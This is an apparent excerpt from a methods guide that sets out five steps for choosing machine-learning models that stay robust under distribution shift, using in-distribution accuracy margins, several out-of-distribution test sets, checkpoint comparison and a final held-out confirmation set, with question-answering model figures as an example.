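1. Name the expected shift. Write down what will change, such as the hospital, the year or the stage of treatment, and which features may stop working. This determines which test sets are relevant. It fails if the real shift is one that nobody thought of.

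2. Keep every candidate within a stated ID margin. The margin is the amount of ID accuracy the developer would give up for robustness, fixed before looking at OOD scores. Candidates should include different training methods and, for fine-tuned models, weight averages. A narrow margin brings back the objection of Teney and colleagues. In the invented cow-and-camel example, the robust model was 15 points below the best ID score, and a margin of two points would have removed it. A wide margin lets in underfitted models. Testing a few models from outside the margin shows whether it excluded anything good.

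3. Compare the remaining candidates on several shifted sets, and decide beforehand whether the average or the worst result counts. With the question-answering models, a two-point margin keeps ELECTRA, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, and ELECTRA has the best average over the five OOD collections (46.1%, against 41.7% and 40.7%). It also relies least on shortcuts. But the result is sensitive to the details. With a four-point margin and no SearchQA, T5 would win, although it relies on shortcuts more. The step also fails if all the sets share a spurious feature with the training data.

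4. Inspect checkpoints. Compare saved versions of each finalist on the shifted sets, since the version with the best ID score may be past its OOD peak. The highest score among similar checkpoints is partly luck, so a peak that appears on several sets and with several random seeds is more convincing than one on a single curve.

5. Confirm the choice on an untouched set from yet another domain or a later period. Test two models on it, the chosen one and the one ID selection would have picked, and compare them on the same examples. The difference is an honest estimate of what the extra work gained or lost in that domain. If the result is disappointing and the developer goes back to choose again, the set is no longer untouched, and the next choice needs a new one. The confirmation can also succeed and still mislead, if the model later meets a shift that the final set did not contain.
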